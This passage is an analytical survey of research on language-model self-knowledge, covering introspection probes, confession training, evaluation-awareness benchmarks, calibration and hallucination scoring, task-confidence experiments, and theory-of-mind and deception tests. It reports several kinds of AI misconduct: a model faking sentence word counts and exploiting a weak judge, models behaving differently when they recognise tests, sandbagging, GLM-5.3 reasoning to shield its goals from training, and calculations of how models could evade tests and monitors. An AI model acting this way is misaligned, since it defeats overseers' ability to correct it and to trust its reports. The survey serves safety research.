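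A model may also contain information that it doesn't report. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, showed a model nine numbered sentences, altered its activations on one of them, and asked it which one. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to answer the same question. Early in the training of the open model OLMo 3 32B, the probe was right 98.3 per cent of the time, while the model was right 11.1 per cent of the time, which is chance. The released base model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, but making the alteration a few layers later in the network cut that figure to 37.7 per cent.

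The probe even did better than chance on an untrained network with random weights. So an alteration leaves an easily detected trace, and a model that reports the alteration need not have any broader ability to inspect itself.

Two other papers found a similar gap between the information inside a model and what the model reports. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a small Qwen model gave the same answer on every usable trial when asked whether anything had changed inside it. Its stated confidence was more informative. Given one altered and one unaltered trial, comparing the two confidence levels would identify the altered one about 65 per cent of the time. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a pattern representing pain into models. The pattern changed the models' behaviour, and they could be trained to name it without error. Without that training, they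 reported it more often than in matched control trials only once, by 2.2 percentage points. On this evidence, developers would learn more about such events by reading a model's activations than by asking it.

### Confessions

Asking a model about itself works better when the question is about something it has just done. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that produces two outputs. The first is the ordinary answer, which training rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The second, written on request, is a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the answer.

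In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model failed to do this but wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence as if it had succeeded. In its confession, it admitted that the counts were wrong. Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted by the software developer and blogger Willison (2026), compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in. Unlike a human informant, the model receives a reward for the tip and also keeps whatever it gained by cheating.

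Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the chance that the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess averaged 4.4 per cent. By OpenAI's wording, that is a share of all answers. A developer deciding how far to rely on confessions needs the share of violations that go unreported, which must be higher. If the model broke instructions in 40 per cent of its answers, it would have hidden or missed 11 per cent of its violations, and if it broke them in 10 per cent, it would have hidden or missed 44 per cent.

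OpenAI also trained a model against a weak judge. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so its true accuracy fell while its apparent accuracy rose. The confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them, because admitting the trick was the easiest way to earn the reward. OpenAI thinks that telling the truth with evidence is generally easier for a model than inventing a consistent story. This may not hold for a model that is much better at persuasion than its judge.

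Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions were therefore limited more by self-knowledge than by honesty, and a model with better self-knowledge should confess more completely. Most of these violations were also visible in the transcript, so the model could find them by rereading its answer, without access to its activations, and another model might have found them too. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, leaves less evidence in the transcript, so a model's private information about what it could have done would be more useful for detecting it.

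Confessions bring misbehaviour to light but do not prevent it. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept on a limited scale.

### Recognising tests

The best-known measurement of evaluation awareness is from Needham and colleagues in 2025. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked nine leading models to identify which were tests. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Two studies from 2026 used the same approach. *EvalDetectBench* used newer transcripts and newer leading models, while Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models, most of them small.

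| Study | Models and material | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues | Nine leading models, all transcripts | Up to 0.83 |
| Needham and colleagues | The same models, transcripts of models acting as agents | Up to 0.95 |
| *EvalDetectBench* | Twelve models, all transcripts | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Nayan and colleagues | 37 open models, ordinary chats | Up to 0.714; people scored 0.819 |
| Nayan and colleagues | Open models, with format and purpose separated | Up to 0.622 |

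In *EvalDetectBench*, the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. Among open models, further training to follow instructions made more difference than size. Thirteen of the 37 did no better than chance.

The last row of the table comes from a check on which cues the models were using. Test questions often have numbered options and tidy wording. Nayan and colleagues used prompts in which some real requests had that format and some tests looked casual. Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary chats but only 0.508 on these prompts, because it had learned to recognise the format. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorted the reasons that compact models gave for their verdicts and found that the larger ones relied more on context. Evaluators can disguise a format fairly easily, but supplying all the surrounding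 detail of a real job will be harder.

Scores also depend on which question evaluators ask. GPT-5.4 almost never called certain transcripts tests when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but it called most of them tests when asked about the interaction's origin. The choice of model used to write the real-use transcripts accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores, and every judge found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike. A comparison between two models can therefore give different results with different questions or transcripts.

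As a rough estimate, a model with an AUROC of 0.89, near the top of this range, could recognise about 80 per cent of tests while mistaking about 20 per cent of real conversations for tests. This assumes that its ratings of the two follow bell curves of equal width. If the model misbehaved whenever it judged a conversation to be real, it would misbehave in about one test in five, and the chance of it doing so at least once in ten independent tests would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If it recognised 95 per cent of tests, that chance would fall to about 40 per cent. A modest improvement in recognition can therefore make a set of tests much less likely to expose such a model. The chance would be lower still if the tests shared giveaways.

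Nayan and colleagues tested whether recognising an evaluation changes how models behave. They gave 35 models harmful requests, and the models complied with 18 per cent on average. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when it stressed that the situation was real. Models therefore became more careful whether the prompt mentioned testing or real consequences. Across the whole study, models' ability to spot tests, the changes in their behaviour and the researchers' ability to alter that behaviour by changing the models' internals were only weakly related, so a single awareness score won't show how far to discount a model's good conduct.

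Models sometimes comment on being tested without being prompted to. *EvalDetectBench* collects several measurements of how often this happens from earlier work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some test runs, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training. Models that don't reason in writing made such remarks less than 1 per cent of the time, but they may still have recognised the tests.

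A model can also recognise a test but misjudge what the testers want. OpenAI describes how a model might correctly recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but conclude that the testers reward obedience. By the end of one stage of training, the model's reasoning about such matters had become so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was being tested or trained.

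Recognition is more worrying in a model that can also act without being noticed. In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave leading models five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and found no concerning level of either. Models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

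### A model that reasoned about its own training

In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, had occasionally reasoned during training about how its current actions would shape the models that came out of that training. It did this without being prompted and appeared to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals just as well.

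Training is the main way developers correct a model, and that correction fails if the model resists whenever it disagrees. GLM-5.3's behavior may still have had some merit, because training rewards are imperfect, and a model that learns to cheat because a faulty test rewards cheating is of no use to its developers. If GLM-5.3 noticed that a reward would teach the wrong lesson and declined to learn it, its developers might have welcomed that, but they did not ask it to decide which lessons to accept. The outcome depends on whether the model is right about what its developers want, and a mistaken model would appear to reason in equally good faith.

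Other models have shown similar behaviour. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a forum post, notes evidence that models sometimes adjust what they do based on how it will affect future checkpoints, the versions of a model produced during training. In some cases the models describe these checkpoints as future versions of themselves.

Apollo could report the episode because GLM-5.3 wrote down its reasoning, and penalising such passages might only teach a model to leave them out. It would be more useful to find out which goals the model was protecting and compare them with those its developers intended.

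### From the laboratory to deployment

Lindsey's introspection experiments add patterns to a model's activations, which does not happen in ordinary conversation, and Lindsey cautions that it is unclear how the results carry over to more natural conditions. Rubin and colleagues give the same caution about their own experiments, which use lists of short sentences. A model that can detect a strong, artificial disturbance may still be unable to report the ordinary processing that leads it to favour one answer over another.

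Measurements of evaluation awareness have a different problem, because researchers get them by asking the model whether it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* treats its scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This holds only if the model answers honestly, and nobody has tested whether it does. The benchmark's transcripts of real use also come from public sources, so they may not resemble the traffic that any one company sees.

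During a long task, a model may also fail to act on what it knows. The forum post on agents distinguishes between whether a model can explain the consequences of an action and whether that knowledge restrains it when it acts. An agent that has spent hours trying to get past an obstacle may give little weight to facts that it would state correctly in a quiz. The same could happen with self-knowledge. A model might describe its tendency to cut corners when asked, then cut them during a task without mentioning it.

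OpenAI could check its model's confessions because it had built the tests to provoke particular violations and could judge whether they had occurred. In real use, developers often have no comparable evidence to check the model's account against. They could mix similar tests in with ordinary tasks, but a model that is good at recognising tests might learn to confess only to violations in those tests.

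## Measurements of calibration: whether models know what they know and can do

It is hard to check what a model reports about its own activations. Its confidence in an answer is much easier to check, as long as someone knows the right answer. Researchers record the model's confidence on many questions, mark the answers and compare the two. Suppose that a model answers ten questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
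|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 5 | 4 | 80 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 5 | 2 | 40 per cent |

The model is overconfident at both levels. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share correct, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = (5/10) × |0.9 − 0.8| + (5/10) × |0.6 − 0.4| = 0.15

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)² over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Suppose a model gives five answers at 90 per cent confidence, four of them correct, and five at 60 per cent, two of them correct. At 90 per cent, each correct answer adds 0.01 and the wrong one adds 0.81, for a total of 0.85. At 60 per cent, each correct answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36, for a total of 1.40. The Brier score is therefore (0.85 + 1.40)/10, or 0.225. A model that always gave 50 per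 cent confidence would score 0.25.

These measures can disagree, as a comparison with two other models shows. Both give the same ten answers but state different levels of confidence. The last column is AUROC, which here measures how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 and 60 per cent, as above | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
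| 60 per cent for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 80 and 40 per cent | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The model that always gives 60 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to double-check. The last model is the first one with its overconfidence removed. Anyone who had marked enough of the first model's answers could make that correction without retraining it.

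### Why models guess

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to each lettered option. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size. Calibration also depended on the question format, since replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

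For open questions, Kadavath and colleagues had the model propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct. The estimates improved when the model first saw several of its other attempts. The researchers also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Models trained to do this on trivia could tell to some extent which mathematics and coding problems they would solve, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. These models might have learned how hard a question is for anyone rather than what they themselves could answer. But when two models had similar ability and different training data, each predicted its own success somewhat better than the other's.

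Other researchers found the same ability, with limits. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models and found them considerably worse than people at recognising the limits of their knowledge. *Do Large Language Models Know How Much They Know?* (Prato, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked models to list everything they knew about a topic and found that large enough models had a sense of how much they knew about it.

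If models have this information, it is puzzling that they so often state falsehoods with confidence. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong.

Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns the initial training on text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. They think a finished product could avoid such errors by answering what it knows and otherwise saying "I don't know".

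The rest of the explanation is that developers train and select models to do well on tests, and most tests give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and "I don't know" earns zero, so even a wild guess is the better choice. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the other gave partial credit at most.

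Their remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the target is 90 per cent, the deduction is 0.9/0.1, or 9 points, and the expected score for answering is:

*p* − 9(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 9

One test of calibration gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, deducts 9 points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for "I don't know". Answering therefore raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right. A model that is 95 per cent sure gains half a point on average by answering, while one that is 60 per cent sure loses 3 points and should say that it doesn't know. Evaluators can change the penalty to set different confidence thresholds and check whether the model declines to answer when it should, without asking it to state a probability.

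Kalai and colleagues want these penalties in the main benchmarks, because a few separate tests of honesty would have little influence while the other benchmarks rewarded guessing. The incentive they describe is real. But they support their argument with proofs and a survey of benchmarks and did not train models under the two marking schemes, so it is unclear how much guessing the new scheme would remove. A model could also learn to avoid guessing only when the instructions mention a penalty, and ordinary users rarely mention one.

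### What a "hallucination rate" measures

The testing firm Artificial Analysis released a benchmark with a penalty for wrong answers in November 2025. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The model has no search tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Its net score runs from −100 to 100:

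net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

A wrong answer therefore costs as much as a correct one earns, which matches a confidence target of 50 per cent in Kalai's scheme. The firm also publishes a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + declined)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. It is usually much higher than the share of all answers that are wrong, and the two are easy to confuse.

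Only three of the first 36 models had a net score above zero, and the best scored 4.8. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39 per cent, but had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. By autumn 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, at 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy but a net score of 46.

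The published figures for these two models are enough to work out roughly what each did with 100 questions:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 59 | 68 |
| Incorrect | about 5 | about 22 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11 per cent | about 69 per cent |

Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly than Gemini, but it usually guessed when it didn't know the answer. Which model is better therefore depends on how heavily errors are penalized. With no penalty, Fable leads by 68 to 59. Gemini leads once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half the credit for a correct one. With a penalty of 9 points per wrong answer, Gemini would score about 18 and Fable about −130, although both would presumably guess less if they were told the penalty.

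A perfectly calibrated model can have a high hallucination rate, because the rate mostly measures how willing a model is to guess, and only partly whether it can tell a guess from knowledge. For example, a model that is 60 per cent sure of each of 100 answers, and gets 60 right, is perfectly calibrated. Its best strategy is to answer every question, which gives an expected net score of 20 (60 right minus 40 wrong). But its hallucination rate is 100 per cent, because it answered all 40 of the questions it got wrong when it could have declined them.

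A low rate does not prove that a model knows much either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1 per cent, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B. The net score has the opposite weakness, because a model can raise it by knowing more without guessing less. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed that model's lead in late 2025 mainly to its accuracy, since hallucination rates were still high.

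Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Rates on the current version of the test still vary widely among leading models, from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest, to about 69 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. By November, newer models led on accuracy, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

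### Confidence in finishing a task

A model that knows which facts it has learned may still misjudge whether it can do a task, such as repairing a program. Confidence about tasks matters more for agents, which work through many steps and can do damage along the way. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) measured this confidence in three experiments.

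In the first experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimated the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks, and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success, but most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although successive Claude models did improve and became less overconfident.

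In the second experiment, a model received nine offers of work in sequence and could accept or decline each. Success paid $1 and failure cost $1. Before each decision, the model saw the results of its earlier jobs. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that the model could do half of them. A model that accepted every offer would earn nothing on average, while one that knew exactly which tasks it could do would average 50 cents per offer.

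GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the offers by the fifth one, and its profits rose. It became choosier, which let it use its existing ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, but that ability did not improve. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so their losses came mainly from estimates that were too high.

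In the third experiment, the models fixed faults in real software, and the researchers asked them for a new estimate of their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models gained confidence quickly on tasks they eventually completed, but they also gained it, more slowly, on tasks they eventually failed. Models that reason before answering did no better than the others.

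The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the levels of overconfidence may not hold for late-2026 models. Barkan and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the first two experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved a short task before estimating its chances. The distinction between the two kinds of confidence doesn't depend on those details. A developer can't infer from a good score on factual questions that an agent will know when to stop and ask for help.

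### Choosing when to try

The skill that earned Sonnet its profit would also help a model trying to evade oversight, or a person using a model for an attack. A failed attempt may expose either of them, so both do better to act only when success is likely. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a cyberattack, in which an agent that can predict its failures has more potential for misuse.

Sandbagging also depends on self-knowledge. A 2024 study by van der Weij and colleagues showed that models told to hide dangerous knowledge could answer the relevant questions wrongly while still answering others correctly. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of research on AI scheming, describes another experiment, in which a model learned that it would not be deployed if it got more than half its answers right. It scored lower than it did without that information, and it wrote in its reasoning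 that it needed to underperform. In both experiments, researchers supplied the instructions or information that prompted the behavior, so the results are evidence that models can sandbag, but little evidence of how often they would do so unprompted.

A model can easily answer badly, but to hit a chosen score it must know which questions it would otherwise get right. Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but believes it can answer 80, including those 60. To score 50, it deliberately fails 30 of the 80, chosen at random. It will get only about 38 right, because it can't actually answer about a quarter of the remaining 50. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to undershoot by enough that evaluators would probably notice, a clue that better calibration would remove.

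### Whether overconfidence protects anyone

Overconfidence could protect overseers by leading a misaligned model to take risks that expose it, though how much this helps depends on what the overseers do next. For example, a model might have 100 opportunities to break a rule and act only when it estimates at least a 95 per cent chance of escaping notice. If the true chance is 95 per cent for 10 of them and 60 per cent for the other 90, a well-calibrated model would act on 10, while an overconfident one might act on all 100.

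| Average number of unnoticed violations | Well-calibrated model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers take no action after catching it | 9.5 | 63.5 |
| Overseers shut it down the first time they catch it | about 7.6 | about 1.7 |

A model's overconfidence protects overseers who respond firmly to the first violation they catch, but increases the risk for those who don't. Even with firm overseers, the overconfident model gets away with its first attempt more often than not, so this is limited protection if one success could be catastrophic.

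The protection that poor self-knowledge provides is also easy to lose. Sonnet became more selective after a few results, and a model could learn its limits from ordinary work before it ever tried to evade anyone. Even if the model's calibration doesn't improve, a person misusing it can use a record of its past successes and failures to discount its claims, much like the correction in the ten-question example. Barkan and colleagues think that poor self-knowledge limits the current risk from several kinds of misalignment, but warn that calibration could improve rapidly.

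Overconfidence, by contrast, can cause harm without a misaligned model or a malicious user. An agent that overestimates itself takes on work it can't finish, and people who trust its estimates find out late. Overconfidence also weakens oversight, because many ways of supervising AI rely on the model to pass doubtful cases to a person. If the model in the ten-question example handled 1,000 cases at 90 per cent confidence, its supervisor would expect 100 errors and get 200. The supervisor could adjust for a steady bias, but Barkan's third experiment suggests that the bias can grow during a task.

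On balance, overconfidence is a poor safeguard. It makes a model less useful every time someone relies on it, and it helps only if a misaligned or misused model makes mistakes that vigilant people catch. Developers therefore have reason to improve calibration and get protection from other sources, such as better monitoring and limits on what a model can access. They would still benefit from knowing how well a model can judge its chances of evading oversight, which factual questions and ordinary programming tasks don't measure directly. Barkan and colleagues propose using control evaluations, tests in which a model tries to get past a monitor in a controlled setting, and asking the model how confident it is that it will succeed. Developers could then compare the model's estimates with how often the monitor caught it.

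## Psychological tests of theory of mind in models

To predict whether a reviewer will notice a violation, a model has to work out what the reviewer believes and where the reviewer will look. Psychologists have tested this ability in children since the 1980s with false-belief tasks, stories in which a character believes something the child knows is false. Researchers now give the same tasks to language models. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covered 58 papers on theory of mind in machines and found that most of the work used false-belief tasks.

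*Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023) includes a story in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes one sentence about what Sam sees when she opens the bag (popcorn) and another about what she tells a friend she has found before opening it (chocolate). The first checks that the model has followed the story, and the second requires it to keep Sam's belief separate from the facts.

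A model could also get both right without tracking anyone's beliefs. Its training data probably includes many such stories, and the model may have learned that the character is always wrong, or that the answer is whatever is printed on the label, either of which would lead it to answer "chocolate".

### Altered stories and stricter scoring

In March 2023 an early version of Kosinski's *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* reported that GPT-3.5 solved 90 per cent of 40 false-belief tasks and GPT-4 solved 95 per cent. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the stories so that the character no longer had a reason to hold a false belief, but GPT-3.5 still attributed one to the character.

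| Change to the popcorn story | Probability that GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" as Sam's belief |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 per cent |
| Sam cannot read | 98 per cent |
| A friend she trusts has told her the bag holds popcorn | 97 per cent |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 per cent |

In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that Mark thought the cat was still in the basket, even though he had moved it. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers a hundred questions like 5 × 5 correctly but can't do 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

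Kosinski then made the test stricter. Each task now had eight stories: the original, three controls in which the character's belief is true, and a reversed version of each, with popcorn and chocolate swapped. To solve a task, a model had to answer two questions about each story and get all 16 right. In the version published in 2024, GPT-3.5 solved 20 per cent of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children. Requiring 16 correct answers exaggerates the difference between the models. If errors were independent, a model that was right on 90 per cent of questions would solve only about 19 per cent of tasks (0.9¹⁶), while one that was right on 98 per cent would solve about 72 per cent.

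The controls rule out the simplest shortcuts, since a model that assumes the character is wrong will fail them. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* that researchers should still test for learned associations, as they do in animal studies.

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 did at least as well as people at understanding false beliefs, hints, irony and stories about misdirection, and its results on new items written to the same pattern gave little sign that it had memorised the answers. The GPT models did poorly on stories altered like Ullman's, but people also failed half of them. Failing an altered story is therefore weaker evidence against theory of mind than Ullman assumed.

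GPT-4 scored lower than people only on the faux pas test, in which someone gives offence without realising it. In one story, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, unaware that Jill has just bought them. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 tended to reply that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that the character knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so its caution had hidden an ability. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people on the original question, but further tests suggested that this came from a bias towards saying that characters didn't know, whatever the story.

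### Harder tests and the mechanism behind the answers

Later tests are more demanding, and their results are uneven. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) tested models on beliefs about other people's beliefs. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them on questions with six layers of belief. But the study's 2024 preprint reported that the order of "true" and "false" in a question could affect the answer, which shouldn't happen if a model has a general grasp of beliefs.

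ExploreToM is a program that searches for stories models find difficult. GPT-4o's accuracy was as low as 9 per cent on some sets of these stories. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, training on the stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so practice can account for a large part of a score. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, on more than 8,000 items of 46 types and found that performance still varied considerably between types.

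Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied how a model reaches its answers, mainly in the open model Qwen2.5-14B. They found components that track a mismatch between a representation and the current state of the world. These components respond when a character's belief or a photograph is out of date, and even in problems with no people or ordinary language. The model may have additional machinery for beliefs. But if its theory of mind relies largely on these general components, a developer who tried to weaken it might also make the model worse at detecting that a manual no longer matches the software it describes.

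### Tests that require action

In most of these tests, the model is a reader. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) made it a participant that had to give characters particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms. For example, to make Olivia wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen, the model could bring her into the kitchen while the machine is there, send her out and then move the machine to another room. Some goals involved only true beliefs, and others required at least one false belief.

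The researchers also turned each task into a story with questions, so they could compare answering with acting. Their published counts give these success rates for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief:

| Model | Answered all the questions correctly | Produced the required beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77 per cent | 80 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81 per cent | 48 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81 per cent | 36 per cent |
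| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84 per cent | 34 per cent |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 per cent | 0 per cent |

GPT-5 scored lowest of the four stronger models on the questions but by far the highest on the actions. An evaluator using only the questions would have picked the wrong model as the most capable of influencing what other people believe. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the human participants, although their results varied less between settings such as a hotel and a military base.

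Models and people both did better when the goal was to produce a true belief rather than a false one. For Sonnet 4.5, the odds of success with a false belief were about a sixth of the odds with a true one. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but it is a weak one. Producing a false belief is harder because the model must also control what the character doesn't see, so the lower scores need not reflect any reluctance to deceive. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the strongest model. Because the researchers assigned every goal, the results don't show when a model would choose to mislead someone.

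### Theory of mind as a safety evaluation

Hagendorff (2024), in *Deception abilities emerged in large language models*, tested deception more directly. In one set of tasks, the model is in a house with a burglar and must choose between two actions, one of which would mislead the burglar. GPT-2 XL chose the deceptive action about half the time, the rate expected from guessing. GPT-4 chose it 99.16 per cent of the time in simple scenarios, according to a passage quoted by Futurism. Models did much worse when the scenario added another layer of belief.

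Misleading a burglar is reasonable, so the high score mainly shows that GPT-4 could tell which action would mislead, and is poor evidence that it would deceive a supervisor. In the 2023 preprint of Hagendorff's paper, scores on false-belief tasks and simple deception tasks also rose together, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.67. This fits the theory that deception requires theory of mind, but newer models are better at most things, so general ability could produce the same correlation.

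*Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (June 2025) proposed making theory of mind a standard part of safety testing. Aoshima and Akiyama hoped this would help developers tell whether a model's deceptive behaviour reflects something like an intention or only a learned pattern of words. They tested 11 open models, all with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, on plain reading comprehension, hints and irony, and false beliefs. Each question had two options, and the score was the probability the model gave to the correct one, so guessing would score about 0.5.

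Reading comprehension improved with further training, but every model's average false-belief score stayed below 0.6. Llama 3 8B's reading score rose from 0.56 to 0.85 after it was trained to follow instructions, while its score for predicting what a deceived person would do fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Aoshima and Akiyama concluded that the models lacked the abilities needed for manipulation or scheming.

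A score of 0.20 is far below chance, however, so the model consistently preferred the wrong option. One possible reason is that a model trained to be helpful and safe favours responsible actions. In one question, Lisa buys a herbal tea without knowing that it is toxic, and the model must say whether she will drink it or return it and report the company. Reporting the company is the responsible choice, but Lisa has no reason to do it. If the model does favour such actions, the test partly measures that preference. The models also had to answer without any reasoning, and Aoshima and Akiyama found no suitable data for testing whether a model could predict or plan the deceiver's side. The low scores are weak evidence about the much larger models in use today.

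Theory of mind may also help the target of a deception. In a simulated negotiation described in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, theory of mind made some agents deceitful and others sceptical, though nobody had programmed either trait. Those agents were much simpler than language models, but the result suggests that a monitor may need theory of mind as much as the model it oversees does.

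### What a helpful model needs it for

People often ask for something other than what they want. Street gives the example of a user who asks for help with filing a tax return and might want an adviser, guidance through the form or a lesson in how taxes work. Mistakes about what a user wants are more serious when the model can act. A user who complains about a boss may want advice on a new project, and an agent that takes the complaint as a wish to quit could send a resignation letter.

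Theory of mind is probably most useful for oversight when it lets a model notice that a supervisor is mistaken. Suppose a reviewer is about to approve a software change because they believe all the tests passed, when several never ran. The model must recognise the belief, see that it is wrong and predict that the reviewer will act on it. Models may fail at the last step. Aoshima and Akiyama describe an earlier benchmark, SimpleToM, on which models often understood what a character knew but failed to predict what the character would do.

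The model must explain the problem at a level the reviewer can follow. But sensitivity to how much a person understands can also make the model's answers worse. Street cites evidence that models give less accurate answers to users who seem less able to check them.

In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested four techniques for improving theory of mind, two based on prompts and two on extra training. They applied all four to Llama 3.1 8B and three to GPT-4o. The techniques raised scores on existing theory-of-mind tests, but none reliably improved results when the models helped simulated users with mathematics, physics, programming or editing. On one set of academic questions, changes in overall accuracy ranged from a gain of 0.25 points to a loss of 1.76.

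The best techniques improved GPT-4o's emotional support slightly, raising its overall score on counselling conversations from 7.37 to 7.58, but one kind of extra training cut Llama's score for ethical conduct by 0.35 to 0.40 points. When 100 people talked with the models and ranked their replies, they showed no significant preference for the improved versions.

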